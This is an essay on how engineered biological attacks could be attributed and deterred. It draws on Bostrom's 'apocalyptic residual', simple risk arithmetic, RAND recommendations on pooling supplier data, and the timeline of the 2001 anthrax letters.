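The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) notes that investigators struggled to determine the origins of the anthrax letters, a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain and COVID-19. They traced the British outbreak to a research site in Surrey but could not say for certain which organisation there had let the virus escape. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory was involved in the origin of COVID-19.

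The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, judges that attribution has improved since 2001 but that the United States is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next attack. In a report summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the commission warns that AI could design organisms that existing methods cannot trace, though AI could also improve those methods. A start-up called Radical Numerics says its model can already identify AI-engineered pathogens. Even if the model works, investigators would still have to find out who engineered them.

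### Bostrom's undeterrable minority

Even perfect tracing would not deter everybody. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Most people would never want to use one, and fear of the consequences would restrain many of the others. But human motives vary so widely that a large population will include a few people who would cause mass destruction even if it killed them. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". If the technology is destructive enough, a single such person can cause a catastrophe, so a society that relies on punishment will eventually suffer one.

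The number of such people depends on how many have access to the technology (N) and what share of them cannot be deterred (r). If ten million people have access and the share is one in a million, then

N × r = 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10

Ten potential attackers remain undeterred no matter how good the logs are. Better attribution raises p in the condition p × S > G, but S is close to zero for these people because they fear neither prison nor death. An author who cannot pay damages may still fear prison. If each of the ten has a 5 per cent chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

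Restricting access works much better in this calculation. If only 10,000 people could use the technology, the expected number of undeterrable users would fall to 0.01. Bostrom therefore considers measures such as limiting access to dangerous technologies and, more controversially, monitoring people closely enough to stop an attack while it is being prepared. He acknowledges that surveillance on that scale could help a tyrant.

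The share of one in a million is an assumption. One in ten million would leave one potential attacker, and one in 100,000 would leave a hundred. People with access may also lack the ability to carry out an attack. In a 2025 trial, AI models did not make novices noticeably better at laboratory work, partly because the models often gave wrong advice, according to an analysis listed by Homeland Security Newswire. But newer models may give better advice, so the trial is a weak reason for confidence.

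If the Justice Department was right about Ivins, he doesn't belong in Bostrom's minority. By its account, he disguised the letters as somebody else's work and posted them about three hours' drive from his home, which suggests he badly wanted to avoid being caught. The department thought he wanted to rescue his failing vaccine programme, and he could benefit from that only if he stayed free. He also had some reason to think he would get away with it, because scientists had not yet developed the tests that later linked the anthrax to his flask. An attacker like that might hold back if he knew investigators could trace the material within weeks.

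Ivins's case also shows a weakness in the argument for restricting access. The calculation assumes that the 10,000 people who keep their access are no more dangerous than everyone else, but they would include those with the most skill and the best opportunities. Ivins already worked in one of the few places allowed to hold the strain.

### Accomplices, preparation and second attacks

Accountability can still reduce the danger from people who don't fear punishment, because they may need help from people who do. Suppose each of the ten attackers needs something from two suppliers or colleagues, each with an even chance of refusing and calling the police. On average, only 2.5 of the ten would get past both. The suppliers have businesses to lose, and records of what they sold make it harder for them to ignore a suspicious order. A lone attacker who already has everything he needs avoids this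 obstacle, and the department believed that Ivins was such an attacker.

Preparation for an attack can also leave traces before any harm occurs. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a report from RAND, an American research institute. The report recommends pooling information from AI companies, DNA suppliers and sellers of equipment, because each company may see only an ambiguous request, while the requests together may form a worrying pattern. Pooling would work even against an attacker who is indifferent to punishment, as long as an investigator sees the pattern in time. It would also require companies to share information about many innocent researchers.

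According to RAND's report, controls on materials and information might stop individuals with few resources, but well-resourced groups, especially states, can get round them, so governments have to deter these groups by making them expect worse consequences if they attack. The individuals Bostrom considers undeterrable may therefore be among the easiest attackers to obstruct, while those who can overcome every obstacle often have more to lose. Deterring a state still requires convincing attribution and a willingness to act on it, and no one is known to have been penalised for the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. False attribution would also be dangerous. The anthrax letters arrived just after the attacks of 11 September and were worded as if Islamist extremists had sent them, so a government that took them at face value might have retaliated against the wrong people.

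Attribution can also prevent further attacks, even if the attacker does not fear punishment, because a person in prison cannot easily mail more letters. An attacker who struck every three weeks could carry out 18 attacks in a year, but only two if arrested after a month.

Officials announced the first anthrax diagnosis on 4 October 2001, and the attacker posted the second batch of letters between 6 and 9 October. To prevent the second mailing, the FBI would have had to identify and arrest the sender within five days at most, but it took ten months just to find the mailbox. No further letters followed even though the sender was still free, so the investigation deserves little credit for the attacks stopping.

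Quick attribution would matter less if the disease were contagious, because an epidemic would continue to spread after the police arrested the person who started it. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so each new group of victims required another letter.
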